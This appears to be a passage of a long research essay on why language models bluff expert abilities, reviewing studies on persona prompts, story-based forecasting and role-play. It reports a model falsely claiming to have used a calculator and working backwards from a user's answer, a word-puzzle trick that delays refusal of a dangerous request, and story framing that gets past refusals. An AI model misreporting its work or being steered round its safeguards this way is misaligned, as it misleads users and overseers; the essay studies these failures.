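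For example, suppose a mechanic listens to customers' engines and then writes to them with a diagnosis. She diagnoses a failed fuel pump in 60% of cases and a failed ignition coil in the other 40%. The model is trained on her replies but has no access to the engine sounds. It will diagnose a failed pump 60% of the time and a failed coil 40% of the time, regardless of which is at fault, and its replies will sound as confident as hers. If she is always right, the model will be right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

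In general, let x be what the model can see, z what only the expert can see, and a the expert's action. The model learns P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(a | x, z), summing over the possible values of z. Sampling an action from this is the same as guessing z and then acting as confidently as someone who had observed it. The model also won't ask the customer what the engine sounds like, because the mechanic never needed to ask.

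This error comes before self-delusion, because the model bluffs in its first sentence, when it has no earlier output of its own to misread. Self-delusion then makes it likely to build on the bluff.

Gao calls the failure silent because nothing in a single reply shows that the model guessed. The model still assigns sensible probabilities to the two diagnoses, 60% and 40%, and a user who regenerated the reply several times would see both.

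Several other parts of the argument are worth noting:

- The missing thing doesn't have to be a fact. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators will use a calculator as rarely as they did.
- A model that knows more than its demonstrators will gather information it doesn't need and then ignore it, so as to answer as badly as they did. Gao thinks this is less dangerous but may mislead people about what the model can do.
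- Putting all the expert's knowledge into the prompt would fix the problem in theory, but people leave too much unsaid for this to be practical.
- Reinforcement learning should favour calibration, since overconfidence costs reward. It also gives the model an incentive to exploit flaws in the reward.

Some direct experimental evidence now supports the part about facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, on people's answers to a range of questions. They first questioned the base model to find out which factual claims in those answers it already knew. They then built three training sets that differed only in the share of known claims. Each had the same prompts, the same number of ordinary answers and the same 302 refusals. After training, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people.

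| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims that evidence supported, in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models had seen equally many examples of refusing, but the ones that had practised stating facts they didn't know almost never refused. The accuracy scores were 69.9, 38.7 and 38.4, but the metric counts a refusal as fully accurate, so much of the gap comes from refusals rather than better writing. The more cautious model, trained only on known claims, also made fewer supported claims in total, 2,679 against 4,268 for the middle one. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and the answers with more unknown claims were also somewhat shorter, but it is close to the experiment needed to test Gao's argument.

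### The ideal expert

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied this kind of reasoning to chat models in *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* (2024). During training, every new fact in the text comes from somebody outside the model, so using that fact helps the model predict the rest. When the model writes, any fact it didn't already know is one it has just made up, but it keeps using such facts the way it learned to in training.

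The post illustrates this with a made-up Princeton physicist who writes that a method called NPsM is the state of the art in simulating exotic pseudoplasmas. A reader who has never heard of NPsM can still infer that the physicist will keep treating it as the best method, and that it probably is. The physicist won't stop halfway through to say that a quick search showed NPsM is out of date, because an expert would already have known.

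According to nostalgebraist, training a chat model steers it towards text that an ideal expert on whatever the question is about would write. If the model then invents a claim, it continues the text as if a reliable author had made that claim. It is unlikely to predict a correction, because an ideal expert would not have been wrong.

The post also points out that correcting this is harder for the people who write training examples. They can write a good answer if they know the truth, but to write a good "I don't know" they also need to know what the model knows. One way to find out is to question the base model, as Becker and colleagues did.

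One commenter asked whether nostalgebraist was claiming that good writing rarely contains corrections or making a point about authors who advertise their prestige. The commenter could see why the first would be true but not yet the second, although they thought a prompt that stressed prestige would more strongly imply that no correction was coming. The distinction matters for confabulated feats because "you are the world's best hacker" stresses prestige without mentioning careful writing.

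Another commenter objected to the example because outsiders can't easily check which method in a research field is best, and a physicist who works on NPsM has an obvious reason to praise it. nostalgebraist agreed but called this a flaw in the example, not the argument. That seems mostly right. The physicist will keep praising NPsM whether or not it deserves the praise, so a model should still predict a consistent text. But the objection does weaken the inference from "an expert wrote this" to "this is true", and a model that has read a lot of self-promotion might learn to discount it.

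The most serious objection came from a commenter who had looked at the written reasoning of o1, an OpenAI model that works through problems before answering. o1 began a sentence that called for a fact it hadn't yet worked out, then backed up and derived the fact instead of inventing one. So the ideal expert can't fully describe every chat model. It describes what imitation produces unless later training counteracts it, as nostalgebraist also says.

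*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how much a model's earlier output affects its later output. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and had the model add its number to a running total. They rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, and checked only whether the model added the next number correctly. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a history with no errors, but got worse after one with errors.

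Here the models became less accurate rather than more confident, but a similar inference could explain both effects. A writer who has made thirty mistakes in a document will probably make another, just as one who has written like a genius will probably continue in that style. A predictor of human text should expect both patterns, even in text it wrote itself.

Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have directed the models toward the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. They also noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers, which could be a simpler explanation.

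Later evidence suggests that reasoning doesn't always solve the problem, since a model may spot a confabulated feat and still build on it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. Even when a model explicitly recognised that the draft was wrong, its own attempt often suffered. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, still did much worse than without one.

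### When nobody knew the combination

The prize-or-frog expert, the trader and the mechanic all had knowledge that somebody could give the model. If the model learns where the prize is before it chooses, imitating the expert works perfectly, and its prediction of a win is correct. The trader's data or a recording of the engine would help in the same way, as long as the model could interpret them.

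The safecracker in the novel is different. If a reader asks how the safecracker found the combination, the novelist may say that 472 sounded good. The hidden variable behind the sentence was a decision about the plot, so the novelist's notes wouldn't help anyone open another safe.

Ortega and colleagues' game shows the difference. Nature places the prize before the expert chooses a box. They note that if the choice came first and determined where the prize was, choosing box 1 really would put the prize there. Fiction works this second way, because the combination becomes 472 when the writer writes "472". A model that writes its own story and predicts that the safe will open therefore isn't mistaken about the story.

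This also limits what the do-operator can fix. It lowers the predicted chance of success from 1 to 1/2 in the expert's games, but leaves it at 1 in the story, because there the safe opens no matter which number the author picks. A model that knows about safes only from fiction could treat every word it writes as an intervention and still predict success. It needs information about real safes, either from other kinds of text or from trying to open them.

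The model may not be able to tell from the words alone which kind of case it has. "She turned the dial to 472, and the safe opened" could come from a novel or from the memoir of a burglar who had bribed a clerk for the number. The model's loss on the number is the same 10 bits in both. Some cases are mixed, such as Trinity's attack on the power station, which is fictional but uses a real method.

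Retraining on real attempts would correct the model's prediction in all of these cases. For a single try at the safe, it would learn to expect a 0.1% chance of success. If it could keep trying, it might also learn to go through the numbers in order, which the safecrackers in its stories never had to do. This would take about 500 tries on average.

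## Does calling a model brilliant make it more able?

Users often start a request with a persona prompt such as "you are a world-class mathematician", hoping to make the model better at mathematics. The prompt can't teach the model a theorem it never learned, because it doesn't change the network. It might still help, since a model doesn't always use everything it has learned, and a role could lead it to write out its working or check for mistakes. When researchers have given models the same questions with and without a role, the role has usually affected how expert and confident the model sounds much more than how often it is right.

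### What an expert role changes

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, gave 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model. The questions covered 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question four times: with no role, with a generic one such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and with two more detailed roles from a library. A text-similarity search selected one of the detailed roles, and a separate model selected the other from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers on a five-point scale without being shown which prompt had produced them.

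| Prompt | Accuracy | Expertise depth | Clarity | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.390 |
| Generic expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.373 |
| Detailed role, chosen by similarity | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.349 |
| Detailed role, chosen by a model | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.382 |

The roles made the answers seem more expert and harder to follow, but no more accurate. Answers with a detailed role were also longer, often with extra caveats and specialist terms. On 850 advisory questions, answers with the model-chosen role scored slightly higher on average than answers with no role (4.403 against 4.376). On 284 questions that asked for an explanation, they scored lower (4.319 against 4.435).

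Another model assigned the accuracy scores here, and a judge that favors technical vocabulary may score jargon as depth. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that is graded against an answer key. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest, as a possible explanation, that a persona makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

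Expert personas had mixed effects on MT-Bench, where a model grades written answers out of ten. They raised the scores for extracting information from a text by 0.65, science and engineering by 0.60, and reasoning by 0.40, but lowered them for coding by 0.65, humanities by 0.20 and mathematics by 0.10. One question was how likely two dice are to total at least 3. Without a persona, the model correctly answered 35/36, since only a pair of ones totals less than 3. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, and its grade fell from 9 to 1.5.

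Hu and colleagues think the science persona improved the format of the answers rather than adding knowledge. Their proposed system, PRISM, trains a model to behave as it would with a persona, but only on requests where the persona helps.

Hu and colleagues also compared expert personas with randomly chosen ones. In models trained on the written reasoning of R1, a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, every persona improved scores for reasoning, coding and science. A persona from the right field had almost no advantage over a random one. If a writer persona helps with code about as much as a programmer persona does, the claimed ability can't be the cause of the improvement. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the longer prompt, which seems to strengthen the model's reasoning.

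Earlier studies also disagreed. In 2023, Salewski and colleagues reported that models did better when impersonating an expert in the question's subject than when impersonating an expert in another. Kong and colleagues reported the same year that a role-play prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy on algebra word problems from 53.5% to 63.8%. They thought the role worked mainly by getting the model to reason step by step. But Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles.

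The oddest result came from a 2024 study by Rick Battle and Teja Gollapudi, who used an automatic optimiser to search for prompts that made models better at school arithmetic. For Llama 2 70B, one of the prompts it selected presented the problems as a *Star Trek* mission, with an answer that began as a captain's log. Being a starship captain doesn't imply unusual skill at arithmetic, and an optimiser that tries enough prompts will find some that happen to suit one model and one set of questions, so this is poor evidence that roles convey ability.

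### Confidence rises with the role

Xiao and colleagues didn't measure the models' confidence, and neither did Hu and colleagues in these comparisons. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured both confidence and accuracy in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o ten questions at a time from MMLU and from GPQA, which has science questions written by people who have or are studying for a PhD. One prompt asked for the answers, and a separate prompt asked how many of the ten the model could get right. The models responded to both prompts as an expert in the subject, as a layman and as a randomly chosen person.

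All three models were more confident as the expert and less confident as the layman, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues calculated the size of the shift as:

(confidence in the role − accuracy in the role) − (confidence without it − accuracy without it)

Suppose a model gets five out of ten questions right with or without the expert role. It predicts that it will get six right without the role and eight with it. The score is (8 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 2, meaning the role led the model to overestimate its result by two more questions.

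The model's estimate could be correct about the character, since a real expert might well get eight right. But the character's answers still come from the same network, so a user deciding whether to trust them needs an estimate for the network. These are older models, and a number between 0 and 10 is a narrow measure of confidence, but the experiment does show claimed ability rising while competence stays the same.

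### Playing down is easier than playing up

Models can also play characters who are less able than the models themselves. In 2024, Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in false-belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. Typically, somebody moves a toy while its owner is out of the room. Young children tend to say the owner will look in the new place, although the owner can't know about the move. Both models gave more correct answers and used more complex language when they played older children. GPT-4 matched real children's development more closely, though in some conditions it answered too well for the character's age.

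A model can play the child by replacing a right answer it knows with a typical wrong one, but to play a genius it would need right answers it doesn't have. Vinge's Law describes the same difficulty for novelists, who have little trouble writing characters more foolish than themselves but struggle to write smarter ones.

Playing a less able character doesn't always make a model perform worse, though. In Xu and colleagues' study, models playing laymen were less confident than models playing experts but about as accurate. Perhaps the models could predict how a three-year-old would get the toy question wrong but not which chemistry questions a layman would miss. Or they may have treated "answer these questions" as an instruction to answer correctly, whoever the character was.

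An expert persona can beat a non-expert persona without improving the model's performance, because roles can also lower performance. Salewski and colleagues' result could mean that playing a physics expert made the model better at physics, or that playing a historian made it worse. We need the model's score with no role to tell which.

Even when a role prompt does better than no role, the role may not have made the model more able. Kong and colleagues' prompt beat a plain question, but if it did so by making the model reason step by step, the model already had the ability. A fair test would match prompts with and without a role for length, room to reason, and number of versions tried, then compare the best of each kind on new questions. Hu and colleagues' random personas come close to matching the expert prompt for length, and compared with them, the expert lost most of its advantage.

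A role can raise a model's score above what it gets on a bare question, but none of these experiments shows a role raising it above the model's best score with good instructions and no role. Few of them looked for this directly, so the evidence for an asymmetry is only suggestive.

### When a label does track skill

In chess, telling a model how skilled to be does work. Online chess sites rate players by their game results. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine versions of a model called Maia, each on games by players in a different rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Each version was best at predicting the moves of players near its own band. A later model, Maia-2, takes the players' ratings as an input, so a user can change the rating to get the moves of a weaker or stronger player.

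The rating works because it appears in the training data alongside moves that reflect the player's skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that players rated 1100 overlook a threat to their queen 30% of the time and players rated 1900 overlook it 3% of the time. A model that ignores the rating will predict both groups' moves badly, so during training the model learns how play varies with rating.

Return-conditioned agents, such as the Decision Transformer that Douglas and colleagues trained on padlocks, use a score in the same way. Call the situation s, the action a and the final score R. A perfect predictor chooses actions with the probability:

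P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Suppose a racing game has 1,000 records of players at a junction. Of these players, 800 turned left, and 8 of them finished with 90 points. The other 200 turned right, and 100 of them finished with 90 points. If we ask for 90 points, the model turns right with a probability of:

0.2 × 0.5 / 0.108 ≈ 93%

Only 20% of the recorded players turned right. If the model plays the rest of the game as they did, it will reach 90 points about 46% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the recorded players. Here the label does make the model better than the average player it learned from, because it specifies which players to imitate.

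Suppose we ask for 200 points, which nobody in the records scored. P(R | s) is zero, and so is P(R | s, a) for both turns. The formula gives zero divided by zero, so the records don't determine an answer. The network will still produce one, based on whatever pattern it learned across lower scores.

Sometimes that pattern continues far enough to be useful. Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer in 2021. On several Atari games, they asked it for a higher score than any in its data. On Seaquest, a submarine game, it beat the best recorded score. They concluded only that it can sometimes extrapolate. One plausible reason is that a long game contains many similar small tasks, and a player who does well at some may do badly at others. A model could beat every recorded player by doing each task as well as the best player at that task.

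The same approach can't supply missing information. Asking a model for a perfect result won't give it the random part of the code in Douglas and colleagues' padlock, and a prompt with a chess rating of 4000 won't give it a strategy that nobody in the records has played. The model may leave its queen undefended less often, because such errors become rarer as ratings rise, but at some point it would need moves that the records don't make likely.

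A label also has to measure skill rather than luck. In Douglas and colleagues' card game, a model that imitated the winners often copied a lucky gamble. Luck affects chess ratings less because lucky wins and unlucky losses tend to cancel out over the many games that a rating combines.

By these standards, "the world's best hacker" is a poor label. Nobody calculated it from results, and it often appears in fiction, where the hacker succeeds but the text doesn't describe methods that would work. "Fields medallist" is better, because it appears alongside real mathematics in some of the training text. Even so, it may help a chat model little. If later training has already pushed the Assistant towards an ideal expert's answers, as nostalgebraist argued, then a user who asks for an expert is asking for something close to what the model already imitates.

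### Stories from the future

The best counter-example is a forecasting study, *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, in which Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events in 2022. They ran the experiment between April and June 2023, when OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of both models' training data. An earlier version had a bolder title, *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*.

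The study compared two kinds of prompt. The direct prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt gave the same list but asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants, using separate accounts, ran each prompt 50 times, for 100 trials in total. The table shows how often the models named the real winner.

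| Award and winner | GPT-4, asked directly | GPT-4, in a story | GPT-3.5, in a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor, Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% | 2% |
| Actor, Will Smith | 19% | 97% | 80% |
| Supporting Actress, Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% | 73% |
| Actress, Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% | 0% |
| Picture, *CODA* | 2% | 18% | 0% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for the acting awards and 10% for Best Picture. GPT-4's stories did much better for three of the awards and somewhat better for the other two. GPT-3.5's stories could be just as consistent when they were wrong. They gave the Supporting Actor award to J. K. Simmons 83% of the time and Best Actress to Olivia Colman 69%.

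Pham and Cunningham also asked for monthly US inflation and unemployment figures. Both models refused every direct request. A story about an economics professor lecturing to students produced mostly wrong inflation figures. They then tried a story in which Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gave a speech looking back from October 2022. GPT-4's unemployment figures in this story followed the real decline, and for each month they were close together and their range included the true figure.

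Its inflation figures were much less impressive, and were closer to what consumers had expected than to actual inflation. For October 2021, just after the training data ended, the middle 90% of its answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. A range that wide is likely to contain the true figure but isn't much use as a forecast.

Powell's expertise may not have made the difference, because the prompts also differed in another way: only his scene had a date. When the Powell prompt included true information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the embargo on Russian oil and gas, GPT-4's inflation figures were lower and further from the real ones.

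As a control, Pham and Cunningham asked about things they thought the models couldn't work out from text written before the cutoff: the last four teams in the 2022 US college basketball tournament and its champion, winning lottery numbers, and the highest-grossing films of early 2022. Both models failed on all of these, with direct prompts and with stories. So setting a scene in the future didn't give them information from after the cutoff, which leaves open why it helped with the Oscars.

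Part of the improvement came from getting the model to answer at all. When asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 declined to choose 48% of the time and gave several names 26% of the time. It chose one person in only 26 trials, and 19 of those choices (73%) were Smith. The story's 97% is still higher, but the gap is far smaller than the one between 19% and 97%. For Best Actress, GPT-4 made a choice in about 60 trials and chose Chastain in 13 of them, or about 22%, compared with 42% in the story, so refusals can't account for all of that difference. The same comparison isn't possible for the economic series because the models never answered directly.

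Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had discouraged ChatGPT from making predictions, since people might use them for gambling or financial advice. In their medical example, GPT-4 wouldn't say what might cause a headache and blood in the urine, but it wrote a scene in which a doctor suggested an infection, kidney stones or cancer.

The models may have seen some of the results in their training data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) says in a footnote that the model's training data included a small amount of material from after September 2021. The failed control questions are evidence against a large leak, because the basketball final was major news within days of the Oscars, but a small leak could still have included film awards.

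The prompts also contained later information. The Academy didn't announce its nominees until February 2022, so the models could see from the list which five people were still in contention. The Supporting Actor prompt may have given GPT-4 a further hint. It lists Kotsur first, ahead of Ciarán Hinds, while the other four lists are in alphabetical order, and published lists of past nominees often put the winner first. GPT-3.5 saw the same list and hardly ever chose him, so any hint from the order wasn't enough for every model.

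**Real knowledge.** The models had probably read a lot about these films and actors, and Pham and Cunningham note that commentators considered Smith a strong contender throughout 2021. US unemployment had been falling since the spring of 2020, so a model could do well by continuing the trend. In these cases the story would be prompting the model to give a reasonable forecast it could already make.

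In May 2024, Pham and Cunningham repeated the experiment with updated models, which helps to separate these explanations. GPT-3.5's training data now ran to January 2022, still before the ceremony. It named Smith in every trial, whether they asked directly or through a story. If the stated cutoff is right, the model forecast his win and didn't need a story to do so. It also named Chastain about equally often with either prompt (52% and 53%).

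GPT-4's data now ran to December 2023 and included the results. Yet when asked directly which film was most likely to win Best Picture, it named *CODA* only 2% of the time. In the story, it named *CODA* every time. The model was not forecasting, because the film had won two years earlier. The story evidently brought out a fact the model already had available, which the direct question usually failed to do.

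This supports Pham and Cunningham's view that the form of the request matters, but it also undermines the direct prompt as a measure of what GPT-4 could predict in 2023. If that prompt can score only 2% on a known fact, beating it doesn't require unusual foresight. The original results most likely come from a mixture of avoided refusals, ordinary knowledge about the films and perhaps some leaked information. Those results cover one ceremony and two models, and Pham and Cunningham call their explanation speculation.

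### Later tests of forecasting prompts

Later researchers used many more questions and scored the probabilities that models gave. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes make the score much worse.

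Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested 38 prompts on 100 forecasting questions with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude models (*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, 2025). All the questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Refusals were rare, at 4.32% for GPT-4o and less for the others, so they couldn't distort the comparison as they had in 2023.

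A short prompt that told the models to act as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, changed the Brier score by −0.001, which is indistinguishable from no change. But it moved the forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 17.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. This resembles what Xu and colleagues found, but the plain forecasts may have been too close to 50%, in which case some of the shift was justified. Several prompts that mentioned no expertise, such as one asking for step-by-step reasoning, had a similar effect.

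Advice about method did little better. Telling the models to start from how often similar events had happened improved the score by 0.011, but this could easily have been chance given how many prompts were tested. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030, one of only two clear effects in the study. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts, added some from other sources, and included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. No prompt in that study robustly improved the score.

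Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested the story method itself. Lu took questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, that opened between July and December 2024, and gave the models summaries of relevant news articles. The direct prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster and asked for a probability. The story prompt asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous experts on forecasting, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the event. The news articles were the same for both. These are some of the median-based Brier scores, where lower is better:

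| Model | Asked directly | In a story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.1352 | 0.1985 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1542 | 0.1842 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.1810 | 0.2345 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1883 | 0.1940 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.1923 | 0.1871 |

Most models did worse in the story, and o3 lost more than half of its advantage over a forecaster who always says 50%. Qwen3-235B's small improvement is well within the margin of error. These models are no longer current, but they are newer than the ones Pham and Cunningham used, and the test has hundreds of questions instead of a few awards.

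Lu's story prompt stressed that the two experts never get anything wrong. Without this instruction, the models sometimes wrote scripts in which the experts admitted that their prediction had failed. The instruction kept these admissions out of the script, but the forecasts could still be wrong.

It may even have made the forecasts worse, because characters who are never wrong have no reason to express doubt. Suppose a model picks the right outcome 80% of the time. If it gives each pick a probability of 80%, its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If it gives the same picks a probability of 100%, its score worsens to 0.2 × 1² = 0.20, even though the picks are just as accurate.

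## Can a model tell that it is inventing the feat?

A model that writes "I'm in" while playing a hacker may hold information internally that nobody has broken into anything. Even if it does, that information may not affect what it writes in character. Its output also may not disclose that the feat is invented, since its training may have rewarded a confident guess more than an "I don't know". Researchers have studied all three possibilities, though mostly with trivia, historical figures and programming tasks rather than superhuman characters.

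### When a chatbot declines to guess

Some of the most detailed evidence about what a model registers internally comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of its network from "features", components that often respond to something recognisable, such as a city or a type of request. They traced how features affected one another to propose an explanation for an answer, then strengthened or suppressed the same features in the real model to see whether its answer changed as expected.

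In one test, researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognise the name. In a chat, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. Outside the chat format, given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". A trace of the model's internal computation pointed to a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format switches on by default. Unless something switches them off, the model declines to answer.

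A familiar name can switch off the "can't answer" features. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed them, and the model said basketball. The researchers then artificially activated the known-answer features while asking about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The model has an internal signal that helps it avoid making things up, but the signal can respond to a familiar name even when the model doesn't have the answer. When researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about Josh Batson,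 a less famous researcher who is one of the study's authors.

A hacking scene might cause the same mistake. Banks and passwords are familiar subjects, so they could suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model has no information about the accounts at the bank in the scene. We also don't know whether those features have much effect while a model is in character, since the model was responding as the ordinary Assistant when it declined to guess.

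These are case studies of one model. The tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the cases they published were successes. Changing an answer often took much stronger activations than the model normally produces. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the trace captures only part of the mechanism.

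### Describing a skill without having it

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the total was near 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

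That is how a school textbook explains addition, but it is not how the model adds. The model learned to add because getting sums right reduced its loss, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Nothing in this training required the explanation to match the calculation.

If a model can describe a method it didn't use, a fluent description is poor evidence that it can carry out the method. In another case, the researchers asked for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation. When the prompt included an answer the user claimed to have worked out by hand, the model worked backwards from it. The user's answer was 4 and the last step was to multiply by 5, so the model reported a cosine of 0.8.

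The model's written working is sometimes accurate. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that it took the square root of 64, as it had written. In the cosine case, the method can't rule out a calculation that the trace missed. But a reader who saw only the written working, or only a fictional hacker's explanation of how he got past the bank's security, couldn't tell which steps the model had performed.

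### Information that arrives too late

Even when the right information becomes active, it may not change the text immediately. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a word puzzle that disguised a dangerous request. The model solved the puzzle and began to comply. Partway through its first sentence, features for the dangerous request were about 80% as active as they were for an undisguised request, but the model still finished the sentence before it refused. Telling it to use no punctuation made the trick somewhat more effective, apparently because the start of a new sentence was the model's best opportunity to refuse.

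A model that has started to list bank balances could be in a similar position. It may have information that it isn't connected to a bank, but the most likely next word in a half-finished list is still another balance. Self-delusion would make this worse.

### Does the role change what the model represents as true?

The evidence conflicts. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study of truth probes, a model playing Aristotle wrote what Aristotle believed, but its internal representation of the truth barely changed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes in Google's Gemma 3. They replayed written conversations to the model and applied a truth probe to yes-or-no questions along the way.

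In one conversation, the AI speaker discusses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The model's representation of basic science stayed roughly the same throughout, but on questions about the conversation's subject, the probe's results reversed, and it scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The researchers had already trained the probe to handle a simpler pretence, in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and every answer should be the opposite of the truth.

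Framing may explain some of the disagreement. When Lampinen and colleagues gave the model a science fiction story clearly presented as fiction, the effect was much weaker. A user who asks for a scene about a hacker also makes clear that the break-in is fictional. The risk may be greater in a long conversation where the model gradually starts claiming superhuman abilities and nobody has mentioned a story. This is a guess based on a few conversations, none of which involved hacking.

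A reversed probe doesn't prove that the model has lost the true answer. The model may now represent what is true for the character along the internal direction it previously used for what is true in the world. Lampinen and colleagues think their results are consistent with role-playing, and warn against assuming that a probe means the same thing throughout a conversation.

### Playing the dead

*Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested behaviour more directly. The researchers had models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked each one questions such as who was US president in various years or who the 41st president was. Marilyn Monroe died in 1962, so a model playing her faithfully shouldn't name George H. W. Bush as the 41st president. The researchers expected the models to answer correctly about the years before a character's death and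 to abstain about the years after it. Without a role, the models answered every question correctly.

| Model | Abstained on questions about events after the character's death | Accuracy in role, when it didn't abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7% | 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | Slightly below 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Under 3% | About 92% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Under 3% | About 92% |

When Llama abstained from a question about the time after its character's death, it still gave an answer in about 60% of cases. As Marie Curie, it said it didn't know who the 46th president was, then had her ask her husband, who told her it was Joe Biden. The model had invented a source within the story for an answer Curie couldn't have known, since she died in 1934 and her husband in 1906.

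The loss of accuracy is harder to explain as good acting, because a character who knows who was president in 1950 should give the right name. Accuracy also fell when the models played six living people. On yes-or-no questions about when artworks came out, Llama's accuracy fell from 85.0% without a role to 38.6% with one, and Gemma's fell from 93.0% to 81.8%.

To see what had changed inside the models, Bai and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a character was dead or alive. A probe on Llama was right nearly 100% of the time when the model had no role, but about 85% of the time when it was playing the character. Llama's answers showed a similar drop. It always answered correctly when asked whether a named person was dead, but was right 88.9% of the time when it played that person and was asked "Are you dead or alive?"

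Another probe estimated the date of a presidential term from the model's internal activity. When the model played a role, the probe's root mean square error rose from 2.6 to 10.8 years for Llama and from 2.2 to 5.4 years for Gemma. The order of events stayed almost intact, which suggests that the role shifted the model's timeline without scrambling it. No probe could reliably identify the year of a character's death, with or without a role. This fits the behaviour of Llama and Claude, which became gradually more likely to abstain around the date of death instead of switching at that date.

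The researchers then gave the models each character's year of death and told them to compare it with the date of the event before answering. For events after the character's death, Llama's abstention rate rose by 75.5 percentage points and Gemma's by 66.1, so part of the problem was that the original prompt hadn't told the models what to do. But accuracy on the questions they did answer fell by another 6.5 points for Llama and 8.1 for Gemma.

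Bai and colleagues did not test characters with superhuman claims, so their abstention rates don't measure how often a model would admit that it can't access a bank's systems. A model playing Marie Curie has to hold back an answer that the character should lack, whereas a model playing the world's best hacker lacks the access that the character should have and must either invent something or break character.

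The general pattern is more likely to carry over. Playing a role made models worse at reporting a basic fact about the character and at giving dates they got right outside the role. By analogy, a model that reliably says it has no network connection might say so less reliably when playing a hacker. Asking the same model about its connection in and out of role would test this. A prompt that includes the limit and instructions to check it might help too. But just as some users want Marilyn Monroe to discuss current politics, somebody who asked for a heist scene may not want the model to break character to explain that it is a chatbot.

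### Why a model learns to guess

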